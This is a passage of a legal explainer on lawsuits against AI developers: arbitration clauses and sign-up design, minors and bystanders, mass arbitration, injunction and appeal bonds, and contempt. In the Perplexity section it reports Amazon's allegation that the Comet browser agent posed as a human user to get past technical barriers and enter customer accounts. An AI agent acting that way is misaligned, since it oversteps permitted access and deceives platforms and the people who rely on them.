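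Google's general terms of May 2024, which also apply to its Gemini chatbot, require consumers to sue in the courts of Santa Clara County, California. Meta's supplemental terms for products such as virtual-reality headsets require individual arbitration of certain disputes, but its general terms for Facebook, dated January 2025, require consumers to sue in California courts.

xAI has changed its approach. When Rose signed up, its terms required arbitration. Under the current version of xAI's *Terms of Service*, disputes go to a court in one of two Texas counties, and to arbitration only if a judge refuses to enforce that choice of court.

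| Developer | Where consumers must bring a dispute | Class-action waiver |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arbitration or small claims court | Yes |
| Anthropic | San Francisco courts | No |
| Google | Santa Clara County courts | No |
| Meta | California courts for Facebook, arbitration for headsets | Headsets only |
| xAI | Texas courts, with arbitration as a fallback | Yes |

Anthropic and Google sell chatbots to the public without an arbitration clause, so AI companies can evidently do business without one.

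Liability caps may matter as much as the choice of forum. OpenAI limits what it owes a user to $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is more, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Anthropic counts only six months, which lowers that customer's limit to $120. Facebook's cap is $100 or 12 months' payments, and Google sets a dollar limit only for business users. These caps apply only as far as the law allows, and California does not let companies limit their liability for fraud or wilful injury. It is less clear whether a cap would hold up against a negligence claim.

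### Whether the user agreed

Courts enforce an online contract more readily when the customer had to do something to accept it. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement* describes three types of online contract. A click-wrap agreement makes the user press "I agree". A browse-wrap agreement only posts terms on the site and treats use of the site as acceptance, and courts seldom enforce it unless the user actually knew about the terms. A sign-in wrap falls between them, with a notice near the sign-up button that signing up means accepting the linked terms.

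Many disputes over AI products involve sign-in wraps. In August, the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied a test based on the page's visual design and the context of the transaction. It found that customers who bought security hardware from SimpliSafe had not agreed to arbitrate because the notice of the terms was too easy to miss.

On 22 October 2026, Judge Noël Wise refused to send Rose's case to arbitration for the same reason (*Rose v. X.AI LLC*, Northern District of California, No. 26-cv-05648). Rose had opened a free Grok account by clicking "Sign up with email", the second of four buttons. The link to the terms was at the bottom of the screen, in what he described as the smallest text on the page. Wise accepted that someone opening an account would expect some terms, but wrote that once Rose had clicked, "the remaining text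 on the page became superfluous". xAI did not make him tick a box or otherwise acknowledge the terms.

Wise adopted the reasoning of *Skaggs v. X.AI*, decided in August. In that case, xAI wanted to move a privacy class action to Texas, but another judge in the same district found that neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen gave users clear enough notice of the terms (PPC Land, *xAI loses Texas venue bid*). xAI's fallback arbitration clause probably would not have helped it, because neither that clause nor the Texas clause binds a user who never accepted the terms.

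In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, Goldman (2026), a law professor who follows online contracts, considers the earlier rulings Wise cited less decisive than she suggested. Goldman also thinks the page may have another flaw, because its notice concerned users who were "continuing" but no button had that label.

Companies often win these disputes. On 30 July, a judge in the same district enforced the clause of Redfin, a property listing site, because its notice was clear enough (Sandberg 2026, *The Power of Clicking Continue*). A California court enforced one against a user of Cruise's app, which displayed its notice in bold type and told people to read the terms. *Rose* therefore matters most to people who signed up on a badly designed page. xAI could protect itself against new users by adding a check box.

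A company could also try to bind existing users by updating its terms. In *Chen v. X Corp.*, a New York federal judge held in October that a user had accepted new terms by pressing "Got it" on a pop-up. Chen had no lawyer, and Goldman doubts that X's argument would have succeeded against a competent one. He told KQED that courts are "inconsistent on this issue".

Courts sometimes also let a company that isn't a party to a contract enforce its arbitration clause when a claim depends on the contract. ChatGPT subscribers have sued Microsoft, alleging that it weakened OpenAI by forcing it to rely exclusively on Microsoft's cloud computing. Microsoft asked to arbitrate under the subscribers' contract with OpenAI. In September 2026 the judge refused, though he also dismissed the users' antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. OpenAI's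 terms extend its liability cap to its suppliers, but the arbitration clause covers only "You and OpenAI".

A company can also lose the right to arbitrate by litigating first. In *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022), the Supreme Court held that this is true even if the delay did not harm the other side. A customer named Uhl is making this argument against Roblox. Gupta Wessler's *Uhl Appellee Answering Brief* (2026) contends that Roblox knew about its arbitration claim from the start of the case but acted inconsistently with that claim.

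### Children who accept the terms

In nearly every state, people under 18 can back out of most contracts. OpenAI accepts users aged 13 and older and requires those under 18 to have a parent's permission. The plaintiffs in the October 2026 proposed class action over children's data argue that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law.

In December 2024, Texas parents sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, and the company moved to send their claims to arbitration. One mother, who testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 as Jane Doe, said the company relied on a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that limited its liability to $100. She also said that the company insisted on arbitration and then refused to take part. Character.AI denied ever claiming a $100 limit in her case. The dispute never produced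 a clear precedent because the company settled with the families who sued it. Their cases ended in October 2026, according to Moen (2026) in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. The company went bankrupt that month, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

A child who rejects a contract may still have to arbitrate, because the judge may let the arbitrator decide whether the rejection is valid. A federal appeals court in Chicago did this in *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a case brought by a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11. The court reasoned that a minor's contract exists until the minor rejects it, so the arbitrator should decide whether she had validly done so.

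Roblox won a similar ruling in a privacy suit. The court sent the case to arbitration despite a child's attempt to disown the agreement, according to the National Law Review, which explains that the sign-up page mentioned the arbitration clause directly below the button. A California judge wondered aloud "where we are as a society" while considering whether to compel arbitration in another suit, which accuses Roblox, Epic Games and Microsoft of addicting children to video games. Law360's *Roblox Addiction Judge Wonders 'Where We Are As A Society'* reports that the remark was directed at the state of the law.

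Parents have their own claims, for medical bills or for a child's death, and generally have not agreed to arbitrate them just because the child accepted the terms. A company could argue that the parent accepted the terms too, especially if the parent set up the account.

### Claims that stay in court

An arbitration clause normally binds only the people who accepted it. In California, a dead person's family can usually bring their own wrongful death claim in court, even if the person had agreed to arbitrate. The clause still applies to claims the person could have brought, which pass to the estate.

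Bystanders may have accepted a company's terms for an unrelated reason. In 2024, Disney argued that a man could not sue in court over his wife's fatal allergic reaction at a restaurant in one of its resorts, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of Disney+. It withdrew the argument after a public outcry. In a similar case involving AI, Ashley St. Clair, a critic of Elon Musk, asked a New York court for an emergency order over explicit images of her that she says Grok generated. Musk's side sued her in Texas, relying on X's terms because she had an X account, Goldman reports. As more people open accounts with AI companies, more bystanders will have accepted such clauses.

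The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, in effect since March 2022, lets people who bring sexual assault or harassment claims choose court even if they signed an arbitration clause or class-action waiver. A judge must decide whether the Act applies. It clearly covers a claim that a person assaulted someone they met through an app. Whether it covers sexual messages from a chatbot to a teenager is less clear, since harassment law developed around workplaces, schools and housing. In a lawsuit by women over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, so it remains in California for now, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

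California also protects the right to request a "public injunction", an order that mainly protects the general public rather than the plaintiff. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a contract must let people seek one either in court or in arbitration. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't override this rule. OpenAI's terms let users request a public injunction in court, but only after they finish arbitrating everything else. A user who wants a judge to order safety changes to ChatGPT for everyone might therefore have to wait a year or more to make that request.

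### What happened to consumers with these clauses

The best evidence on how these clauses work comes from banking, where Congress ordered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, to study them after the financial crisis. Its March 2015 report combined arbitration records, court dockets, class settlements and a survey of about 1,000 credit card holders.

Consumers and companies filed 1,060 disputes with the American Arbitration Association in 2010 and 2011 over six kinds of financial product. By the time of the study, arbitrators had decided 341 of them, and 32 consumers had won something on their own claims, totaling $172,433 in damages and $189,107 in debt relief. By contrast, federal class settlements between 2008 and 2012 had paid or were due to pay at least $1.1 billion to 34 million people. Fewer than 7% of surveyed cardholders with an arbitration clause understood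 that they couldn't sue in court.

The bureau also tested the claim that arbitration keeps prices down. Several large card issuers had dropped their clauses for a few years as part of a legal settlement. The bureau compared them with other issuers and found no significant evidence that they had raised prices.

Banking groups and the law professors Jason Johnston and Todd Zywicki interpret the same numbers differently. The 32 winners in arbitration received about $5,389 each in damages, while the average payment in a class settlement was about $32. In most of the study's class actions, the class received nothing, often because the company settled with the named plaintiff alone. Most arbitrations ended in private settlements or in ways the bureau could not see, so the 32 awards understate what consumers received. The study also did not measure the refunds that banks frequently give customers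 who complain.

The averages are a poor guide because the 32 people who won arbitration awards had claims large enough to pursue alone, and most of the 34 million class members did not. Someone who lost $32 would not have received $5,389 in arbitration. The critics are right that the study can't show how many customers had a good claim and gave up. But even if private settlements were worth a hundred times as much as the awards, the total would be about $17 million, or less than 2% of what class members received.

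In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau banned class-action waivers in the arbitration clauses of most consumer financial contracts. Congress overturned the ban three months later, after a 51–50 Senate vote, and the bureau can't issue a similar rule without a new law.

### Mass arbitration

Plaintiffs' lawyers eventually learned to use arbitration clauses against the companies that wrote them. The companies had promised to pay most of the cost of arbitration, which looked cheap when almost nobody filed. In a mass arbitration, a law firm signs up thousands of customers online and files an individual claim for each, and the company owes a fee on every claim before anyone considers its merits.

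DoorDash, a food delivery company, faced claims from 5,010 couriers who said it should have treated them as employees. The arbitration fee was $1,900 per claim, or $9.5 million in total. DoorDash balked and tried to settle through a class action instead, although it had made its couriers give up class actions. In February 2020 Judge William Alsup ordered it to arbitrate. For a $90 claim like Rose's, a $1,900 fee would be 21 times the amount in dispute, so a company would save money by paying every claimant in full, including those with weak claims. Business groups therefore call mass arbitration extortion.

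Under California law, a company that doesn't pay its arbitration fees within 30 days can lose the right to arbitrate. In 2025, the state's highest court limited this penalty to companies that failed to pay wilfully, fraudulently or through gross negligence.

Some companies responded by abandoning arbitration. Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 after about 75,000 claims over its Echo speakers. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, dropped its own in 2024 and then tried to end the cases that gamers had already filed. Law360's *Valve Order Allows 15K Antitrust Arbitrations To Be Closed* reports that in 2026 a federal judge in Seattle refused to stop the closure of nearly 15,000 of these cases because the gamer who asked had not shown that closing them would cause irreparable harm.

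Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, rewrote their terms to use a new arbitration provider whose rules were designed for large groups of claims. When many similar claims arrived, an arbitrator would decide three test cases and apply the results to the rest, including to people who had no say in those cases and might not know about them. The rules also severely limited discovery and the length of a complaint. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the agreement because it was extremely unfair under California law. The court separately held that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't protect a process so different from ordinary arbitration.

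OpenAI's version is milder. If the same or similar lawyers file at least 25 similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. With 5,000 claimants and a $1,900 fee, OpenAI would pay $190,000 for 100 batches instead of $9.5 million for individual cases, which removes 98% of the leverage that fees give claimants. But all 50 people in a batch take part in their own case, so the clause avoids the worst feature of Live Nation's. They can also share an expert, but a $200,000 expert would still cost each of them $4,000, far too much for a $90 claim.

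The company also chooses the arbitration provider when it writes the contract, which gives the provider a reason to keep companies happy. In a proposed class action, consumers accuse the American Arbitration Association of holding an illegal monopoly over consumer arbitration. A federal court in Arizona let that suit go ahead in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Arbitration Organization Must Contend With Antitrust Suit* (2026).

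### Bills to ban the clauses

Only Congress can reliably ban arbitration clauses in AI contracts. States can give people new rights to sue, as California did for users of companion chatbots, but the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that forbid arbitration of particular claims. If a state adopted the Future of Life Institute's model bill, courts would probably strike down its ban on forced arbitration unless Congress had allowed such bans.

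The broadest federal proposal is the Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal Act, which would void clauses signed before a dispute arises in consumer, employment, antitrust and civil rights cases. The House of Representatives passed it in 2019 and 2022, but the Senate never voted on it. Supporters introduced it again in 2025. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the same year, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems and forbid developers from using contract terms to waive rights, dictate the forum or unreasonably limit liability. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

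### How the clauses affect the three plaintiffs

Chatbot users have the most to lose from these clauses. Someone in the position of Mariah Hill or Garrett Works who had accepted OpenAI's terms and not opted out could have to arbitrate, unless the sign-up page was as poorly designed as Grok's. A claim for months of psychosis and lost wages might be worth several hundred thousand dollars, so a lawyer would probably still take it. But the user would lose the jury, the chance of setting a precedent and most of the publicity, and might also have to fight the $240 cap. The clause would do more damage to users with smaller injuries. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* reports that a privacy class action filed against OpenAI in May 2026 seeks $5,000 per violation for what the plaintiff estimates are millions of people. For one million people with one violation each, that is $5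 billion. If the class-action waiver holds, OpenAI would face only the few who file alone or join a mass arbitration.

Bystanders can usually stay in court. Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, so OpenAI has no contract with her to enforce. Her son did, so his estate's claims over his own death may be subject to OpenAI's arbitration clause, even though both deaths followed from the same conversations. The woman whose ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT against her would be in a weaker position if she had her own account, because the clause covers any claim relating to OpenAI's services, though a judge might well refuse to apply it to her claims.

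Arbitration clauses hardly affect the advocacy group. It is suing over its own diverted resources, not as a customer, and it seeks an order to protect the public. *McGill* preserves the right to seek such an order in California. If the group has ChatGPT accounts for its staff, OpenAI might invoke the terms of those accounts, but business accounts fall under a separate contract.

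## Injunction bonds and appeal bonds

A plaintiff who has standing and is not bound by an arbitration clause can ask a judge for an injunction to stop a company's conduct while the case is pending. If the judge grants it and the company later wins, the injunction bond determines how much of the company's compliance costs the plaintiff must pay.

### How an injunction bond works

Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, lets a judge issue a preliminary injunction or temporary restraining order "only if the movant gives security". The movant is the party asking for the order, usually the plaintiff. The judge sets the amount, which should cover the defendant's costs and damages if the order wrongly restrains the defendant. The federal government and its agencies don't have to give security.

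A plaintiff can deposit cash with the court, but more often buys a bond from a surety, a company that promises to pay if the plaintiff doesn't. The surety charges an annual fee, often one or two percent of the bond amount, and usually requires collateral for large bonds. A $10 million bond might cost $100,000 to $200,000 a year and tie up assets worth as much as $10 million, which a large retailer can afford but most charities can't.

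A defendant can collect on an injunction bond if it turns out it had the right to do what the injunction forbade. Nobody owes anything on the bond until a final judgment in the defendant's favour, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 214 Injunctions*, and the defendant has to prove its losses. In 1990 a federal judge stopped the toy company Galoob from selling the Game Genie, a device that let players alter Nintendo's video games, and Nintendo posted a $15 million bond. The courts later decided the Game Genie was lawful, and Galoob collected the whole $15 million for a year of lost sales. Verizon collected $16 million after a court made it keep serving a smaller phone company that had not paid its fees, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld that result in 2007.

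Galoob could not have collected more than $15 million even if it had lost $50 million. A wrongly enjoined company can generally recover only from the bond, so the bond's amount caps its compensation unless the plaintiff acted in bad faith. For this reason, Judge Frank Easterbrook advised trial judges in *Mead Johnson v. Abbott Laboratories* (2000) to err on the high side when setting bonds. He reasoned that a bond that is too high costs the plaintiff only a larger fee, while one that is too low leaves the defendant with a loss it can never recover. That reasoning works for Mead Johnson and Abbott, two large makers of infant formula, but a plaintiff who can't get the higher bond loses the injunction.

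The same limit protects plaintiffs. A charity that posts $1,000 risks only $1,000, whatever the order costs the company.

The bond requirement in Rule 65(c) applies only to orders that a court issues before deciding the case. A plaintiff who wins at trial can get a permanent injunction without a bond, but in the Northern District of California the median time for a civil case to reach trial is about three years. The requirement therefore matters most to plaintiffs who believe the harm will be irreversible by then.

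### Antitrust suits and California courts

Private antitrust plaintiffs face a separate bond requirement under Section 16 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 federal antitrust law. Section 16 lets private parties and states sue to stop violations, but a court can grant a preliminary injunction only if the plaintiff posts a "proper bond" against damage from an injunction that should not have been granted. Because the requirement is statutory, a judge needs a better reason to waive it than the general discretion that many judges find in Rule 65(c). Some private suits over AI are antitrust suits, including the one ChatGPT subscribers brought against Microsoft.

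In California's state courts, section 529 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires an "undertaking", which serves the same purpose as an injunction bond. The judge must set an amount, and the company can object that it is too low. If the judge agrees and the plaintiff doesn't post more, the judge must lift the injunction. In *ABBA Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991), an appeals court rejected an undertaking of $1,000 because the trial judge had not properly accounted for the defendants' lost profits and legal fees.

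California exempts public bodies and people seeking protection from domestic violence from its injunction bond requirement. A judge may also excuse a plaintiff who is indigent and can't find a surety. The statute has no general exception for people who sue in the public interest.

### Whether a judge may waive the bond

Dan Huff, a lawyer, has argued from the text and history of Rule 65(c) that judges must require a bond. The words "only if" sound mandatory, and the rule exempts only the federal government, which suggests that its drafters meant to exempt no one else. In *Russell v. Farley* (1881), the Supreme Court let judges decide whether to require security for an injunction. In the Clayton Act, Congress then barred courts from issuing preliminary injunctions or restraining orders without security, and the drafters of the federal rules included the requirement in Rule 65(c) in 1938. The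 Justice Department's manual also treats the wording as mandatory, citing a 1964 Ninth Circuit decision.

Judges have nevertheless waived bonds or set very small ones for about fifty years, mostly for plaintiffs who sue on behalf of the public. A trial judge ordered Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, to post $4.5 million if it wanted to delay an expansion of San Francisco's airport. The Ninth Circuit cut the amount to $1,000 in 1975 because the larger bond would have kept the group from getting the project reviewed. Judges who take this approach rely on the part of the rule that leaves the amount to the court. In *Diaz v. Brewer* (2011), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the amount can be zero. The Third Circuit has been much stricter and treats the bond as almost mandatory.

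Huff has the better textual argument. The rule requires an amount proper "to pay the costs and damages" of a wrongly restrained defendant, which is hard to reconcile with a $100 bond when the defendant could lose millions. But under either reading, a judge can set a very low bond when the defendant has shown no likely loss. The readings differ when the likely loss is large and the plaintiff can't cover it. In those cases, a strict reading would make some laws unenforceable in practice, because Congress has often relied on private groups to enforce environmental and civil rights statutes, and few of them could post millions of dollars.

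The lack of a settled approach also makes bonds hard to predict. Erin Connors Morton found in a 1995 article in the *Hastings Law Journal* that judges in similar suits by retirees had set bonds of $250 and $7 million. A lawyer who can't tell a client how large a bond to expect may advise against asking for an early injunction.

### The 2025 memorandum

In March 2025 President Trump tried to get courts to apply the stricter reading in suits against the federal government. His memorandum, *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)*, blames "activist judges" for leaving taxpayers with the cost of wrongly issued orders. It directs agencies to ask for security equal to the government's potential costs and damages, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

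A president can tell agencies to request bonds, but judges decide whether to require them. Most judges who ruled against the administration continued to set nominal bonds or none. The Supreme Court was more receptive. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), it let the administration stop paying teacher-training grants while a lawsuit continued, partly because the government was unlikely to get the money back, and it noted that the trial judge had declined to require a bond. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have made judges' contempt power depend on whether they had required a bond, but it did not become law.

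The memorandum doesn't cover suits between private parties, such as a user's or charity's suit against an AI developer. Its main relevance to AI so far is in a case that an AI developer brought.

### Anthropic's $100 bond

Anthropic sued the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, after it labelled the company a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ordered Anthropic to post a $100 bond. In the ruling, reprinted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin relied on the strength of Anthropic's case and the lack of evidence that the injunction would harm the government. The injunction did not require the department to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from switching to other suppliers.

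Little harm to the defendant is a better reason for a low injunction bond than a strong case for the plaintiff. The defendant collects on the bond only if the judge was wrong to grant the injunction, and by then it has suffered the full loss. Suppose an order would cost a defendant $100 million and the judge is 90% sure that the plaintiff will win. If the judge discounts the bond to $10 million for that reason and turns out to be wrong, the bond will leave $90 million of the loss uncovered.

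The government said on 2 April that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic has since asked Lin for a permanent injunction, as Parloff reported for the legal affairs site Lawfare. Anthropic would not need to post a bond for a permanent injunction.

### Perplexity's $1 billion request

Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Both companies could afford good lawyers. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon claimed that Comet posed as a human user to get around technical barriers, while Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competitor that threatened Amazon's advertising. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026,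 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win under federal and California hacking laws. She ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of password-protected accounts.

Perplexity asked for a bond of at least $1 billion, basing the figure on its market value. That was about 5% of the $21 billion at which investors had valued the company, according to Courthouse News. Chesney required no bond. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* gives two reasons: the order did not affect all of Perplexity's investment in Comet, let alone the company's value, and there was too little evidence to estimate the dollar loss from losing access to Amazon accounts. When she weighed the hardships, Chesney also noted that customers could still use Comet on other websites.

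The judge refused to suspend the order during an appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to do so, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. Perplexity appealed.

Under the ruling, a company that wants a large bond has to show what the particular restriction will cost it, even when the plaintiff could easily post $1 billion, as Amazon could. This helps plaintiffs who ask for narrow orders more than those who want to stop a company's main activity, because the loss from stopping a main activity is larger and easier to prove.

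### Paramount's $1.88 billion request

Paramount agreed in February 2026 to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, a rival film and television company, for about $110 billion. Twelve states sued in July to block the merger, and the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, brought its own suit. On 20 July, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the companies not to merge for 14 days. Her *Order Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) waived the bond because the states were suing to "enforce important public interests". The companies had conceded that delay would cost them nothing until the end of September, so the waiver put little money at risk.

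*Judge rejects bid to block Paramount Warner Bros merger* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that the same judge had just refused to stop the merger for a group of private plaintiffs, who had offered no evidence. An injunction bond becomes an obstacle only after a plaintiff has persuaded the judge that an injunction is otherwise justified.

Paramount then agreed, in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Not to Close* (2026), not to close the deal until five days after a decision or 1 June 2027, whichever came first. The judge set a trial for March. From October, Paramount would owe Warner's shareholders a "ticking fee" of 25 cents a share for every quarter the deal stayed open. The fee came to about $650 million a quarter, according to Axios' *Paramount wants states, WGA to post $1.9B bond* (2026).

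In August Paramount asked the judge to make the states and the Guild post a $1.88 billion bond to cover the largest possible ticking fee and its financing costs. Eight months of the fee would total about $1.73 billion, which leaves roughly $150 million for financing. Paramount wanted the judge to lift the order if the plaintiffs didn't post the bond by 30 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paramount seeks $1.88 billion bond to cover financial losses from blocked merger*.

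The states replied that Paramount had brought the costs on itself by offering the fee (Chmielewski, *California, Writers Guild ask court to reject Paramount request*, 2026). Paramount answered that section 16 and Rule 65(c) both require a bond and that the public interest doesn't excuse anyone from posting one (MLex, *Parmount asks court to grant $1.88bn bond in WBD case*, 2026).

The Justice Department, which had already approved the merger, joined in on 15 September. The states had argued that they would owe a bond only if a court found that it should not have granted the injunction. Lindsay (2026), in *Trump's DOJ Says States Should Pay Paramount's $1.88 Billion Bond*, reports that the department rejected this reading and saw "no legitimate basis" for refusing to post one. The states' reading seems weak, because security that a plaintiff posts only after losing would not secure much. But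 the department also said that the states would owe a bond only if the order was truly an injunction, according to Law360's *DOJ Says States Could Owe Bond In Paramount Merger Case*. Paramount had agreed to the order to avoid a hearing that it might have lost.

Martínez-Olguín had planned to hear the bond motion on 21 September, but the states and the Guild both announced settlements that day, and she seems never to have ruled on the motion. She approved the states' settlement on 30 September, which let the merger go ahead (ABC News' *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout* (2026)).

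Paramount agreed to pay $17.5 million into the Guild's health plan, cover its legal fees and avoid layoffs in CBS News' broadcast division for five years. The Guild still opposed the merger but said it could not spend millions of dollars on a trial without the states (Fuster, 2026, *WGA Settles Paramount Merger Lawsuit for 5-Year CBS Layoff Pause*). It cited the cost of the trial, not the bond, so the bond request may not have been decisive. Still, a union that can't pay for a trial could not have posted a $1.88 billion bond, and once the states had settled, it would have faced Paramount's demand for one alone.

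AI developers could make the same kind of claim as Paramount, because they sign large contracts for computing power years in advance. Anthropic alone has roughly $800 billion in such commitments. Plaintiffs could reply, as the states did, that the developer chose to sign the contracts. Without a ruling in the Paramount case, it is unclear which side a judge would favour.

### A bond for a 90-day halt to training

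Suppose a federal judge stops one developer from starting its next training run for 90 days. In this invented example, the developer has rented computing power for the run at $20 million a day and pays the staff assigned to it $1 million a day. It expects the finished model to earn a profit of $30 million a day, which will now start 90 days late.

| Loss over 90 days | Developer's request | After the *Perplexity* reasoning |
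|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | $1.8 billion | $450 million |
| Staff | $90 million | $0 |
| Delayed profit | $2.7 billion | $0 |
| Total | $4.59 billion | $450 million |

Chesney counted only losses that came from the restricted activity, and Comet could still visit other websites. The developer can likewise use its rented chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. If that uses three quarters of them, the loss on computing power falls to $450 million. Its staff can work on something else. The delayed profit is a forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet, so a judge could find, as Chesney did, that the evidence doesn't support a figure.

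The developer might have stronger evidence than Perplexity did for that last item. If revenue jumped after each of its previous releases, it could use those records to estimate what a delay would cost. But to prove any of these losses, it would have to show the court its computing contracts and explain how it uses its chips, which developers prefer to keep secret. If it refused, the court could set the bond at zero.

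At a 1% annual fee, a $4.59 billion bond would cost the plaintiff about $46 million a year and a $450 million bond would cost $4.5 million a year, before any collateral. If the plaintiff were a public-interest group, a judge in the Ninth Circuit could follow the airport case and set the bond at $1,000.

A low bond limits what the developer can recover if the halt was a mistake. If the halt cost $4.59 billion, a $450 million bond would leave the developer with more than $4 billion in losses that it could never recover. The judge has to weigh that hardship before granting the order, so a plaintiff who persuades the judge to waive the bond may make the judge more reluctant to issue the order.

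### Appeal bonds

Appeal bonds protect the plaintiff. A plaintiff who wins money from a company at trial can normally start seizing its assets soon afterwards (after 30 days in federal court) unless the company posts an appeal bond. If the company loses the appeal and can't pay, the surety that issued the bond pays instead. A young AI company may run out of money during an appeal, which can take a year or more.

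In federal court, an appeal bond typically covers the full judgment plus interest and costs, though a judge may accept less. California requires one and a half times the judgment when a surety company provides the bond. A $200 million judgment against OpenAI in state court in San Francisco would therefore require a $300 million bond from a surety company.

Very large verdicts can make an appeal bond unaffordable. A Texas jury awarded the oil company Pennzoil $10.5 billion against its rival Texaco in 1985. Texas law required a bond for the whole amount, and Texaco went bankrupt in 1987 while still trying to appeal. It later settled for $3 billion.

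Tobacco companies persuaded legislators to limit appeal bonds. In *Engle v. Liggett*, a class action by Florida smokers, a jury found the companies liable. In the spring of 2000, before the jury decided on punitive damages, Florida's legislature capped the appeal bond in such cases at $100 million for each company. That July the jury awarded $145 billion, more than the companies could have paid.

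In *Price v. Philip Morris* (2003), an Illinois judge ordered the company to pay $10.1 billion for misleading people who smoked "light" cigarettes, and set the appeal bond at $12 billion. Philip Morris warned that it might go bankrupt and miss a payment to the states under the industry's 1998 settlement with them. Dozens of state attorneys general, whose states' budgets depended on that money, supported the company's request for a smaller bond. The judge reduced it, and many more states capped appeal bonds. Altria, the parent of Philip Morris, has told investors that 47 states limit appeal bonds in some way or require none.

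Some state caps on appeal bonds protect only tobacco companies. California's $150 million cap applies to companies that joined the 1998 tobacco settlement, so it would not cover an AI developer. Texas limits the bond for any defendant to $25 million or half its net worth, whichever is less. After a $10 billion verdict, an AI developer would have to post $15 billion in California but at most $25 million in Texas, where xAI's terms require users to bring disputes.

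Courts overturned the awards in both *Engle* and *Price*, so full appeal bonds could have bankrupted companies over judgments that did not stand. That is a good argument for some limit, but a cap also means that a plaintiff with a sound verdict may not collect the full award if the company fails during the appeal. Legislators have protected large defendants from appeal bonds they can't afford, but Rule 65(c) doesn't guarantee the same protection to plaintiffs seeking injunctions, who depend on the judge's discretion.

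### Bonds and the three plaintiffs

An injured chatbot user seeking compensation doesn't need an injunction bond but benefits from an appeal bond. If the case goes to arbitration, the appeal bond protects the user only after a judge has turned the arbitrator's award into a judgment and the company has appealed.

A bystander who seeks a preliminary injunction may have to post a bond, but probably a small one. If the woman whose ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT against her got an order closing his account for 90 days, OpenAI would lose $60 on a $20 monthly subscription. An order to redesign ChatGPT for everyone could require a larger bond, because OpenAI could claim engineering costs and lost customers.

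The advocacy group faces the greatest risk from a bond. An early order against all five developers could require five times the bond in the example above, or $2.25 billion. The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 can probably establish standing more easily in California's courts than in federal court, but they face stricter bond rules there. A federal judge in San Francisco could waive the bond in the public interest, while a state judge has to follow section 529. The state judge could still set a low bond if the companies failed to prove their losses, or excuse the nonprofits as indigent, though an organisation with a paid staff may not qualify. The nonprofits can avoid the bond by asking only for a permanent injunction, but they would then have to wait for a trial.

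Bond requirements are easier on state officials than on private plaintiffs. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and it is unlikely to have to post a large bond because Florida's court rules let a judge excuse the state from posting one.

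## Contempt: making a company obey a court order

An injunction is harder to enforce than an award of damages, because usually only the company can do what the judge ordered. The judge's main tool is contempt, which can be civil or criminal.

### Civil and criminal contempt

A judge can use civil contempt to make a company obey an order or to compensate the plaintiff for losses caused by its disobedience. A judge might fine a company $1 million a day until it removes a feature. The company can stop the fines at any time by obeying, which lawyers call purging the contempt. Because the company controls how much it pays, the judge can impose the fine after an ordinary hearing, without a jury. The plaintiff must prove disobedience by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil trials.

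Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened. The accused gets most of the protections of a criminal trial, including proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, if the penalty is serious, a jury. The plaintiff doesn't control the case. A federal judge normally asks the US attorney to prosecute and appoints another lawyer if the government declines. The president can also pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff.

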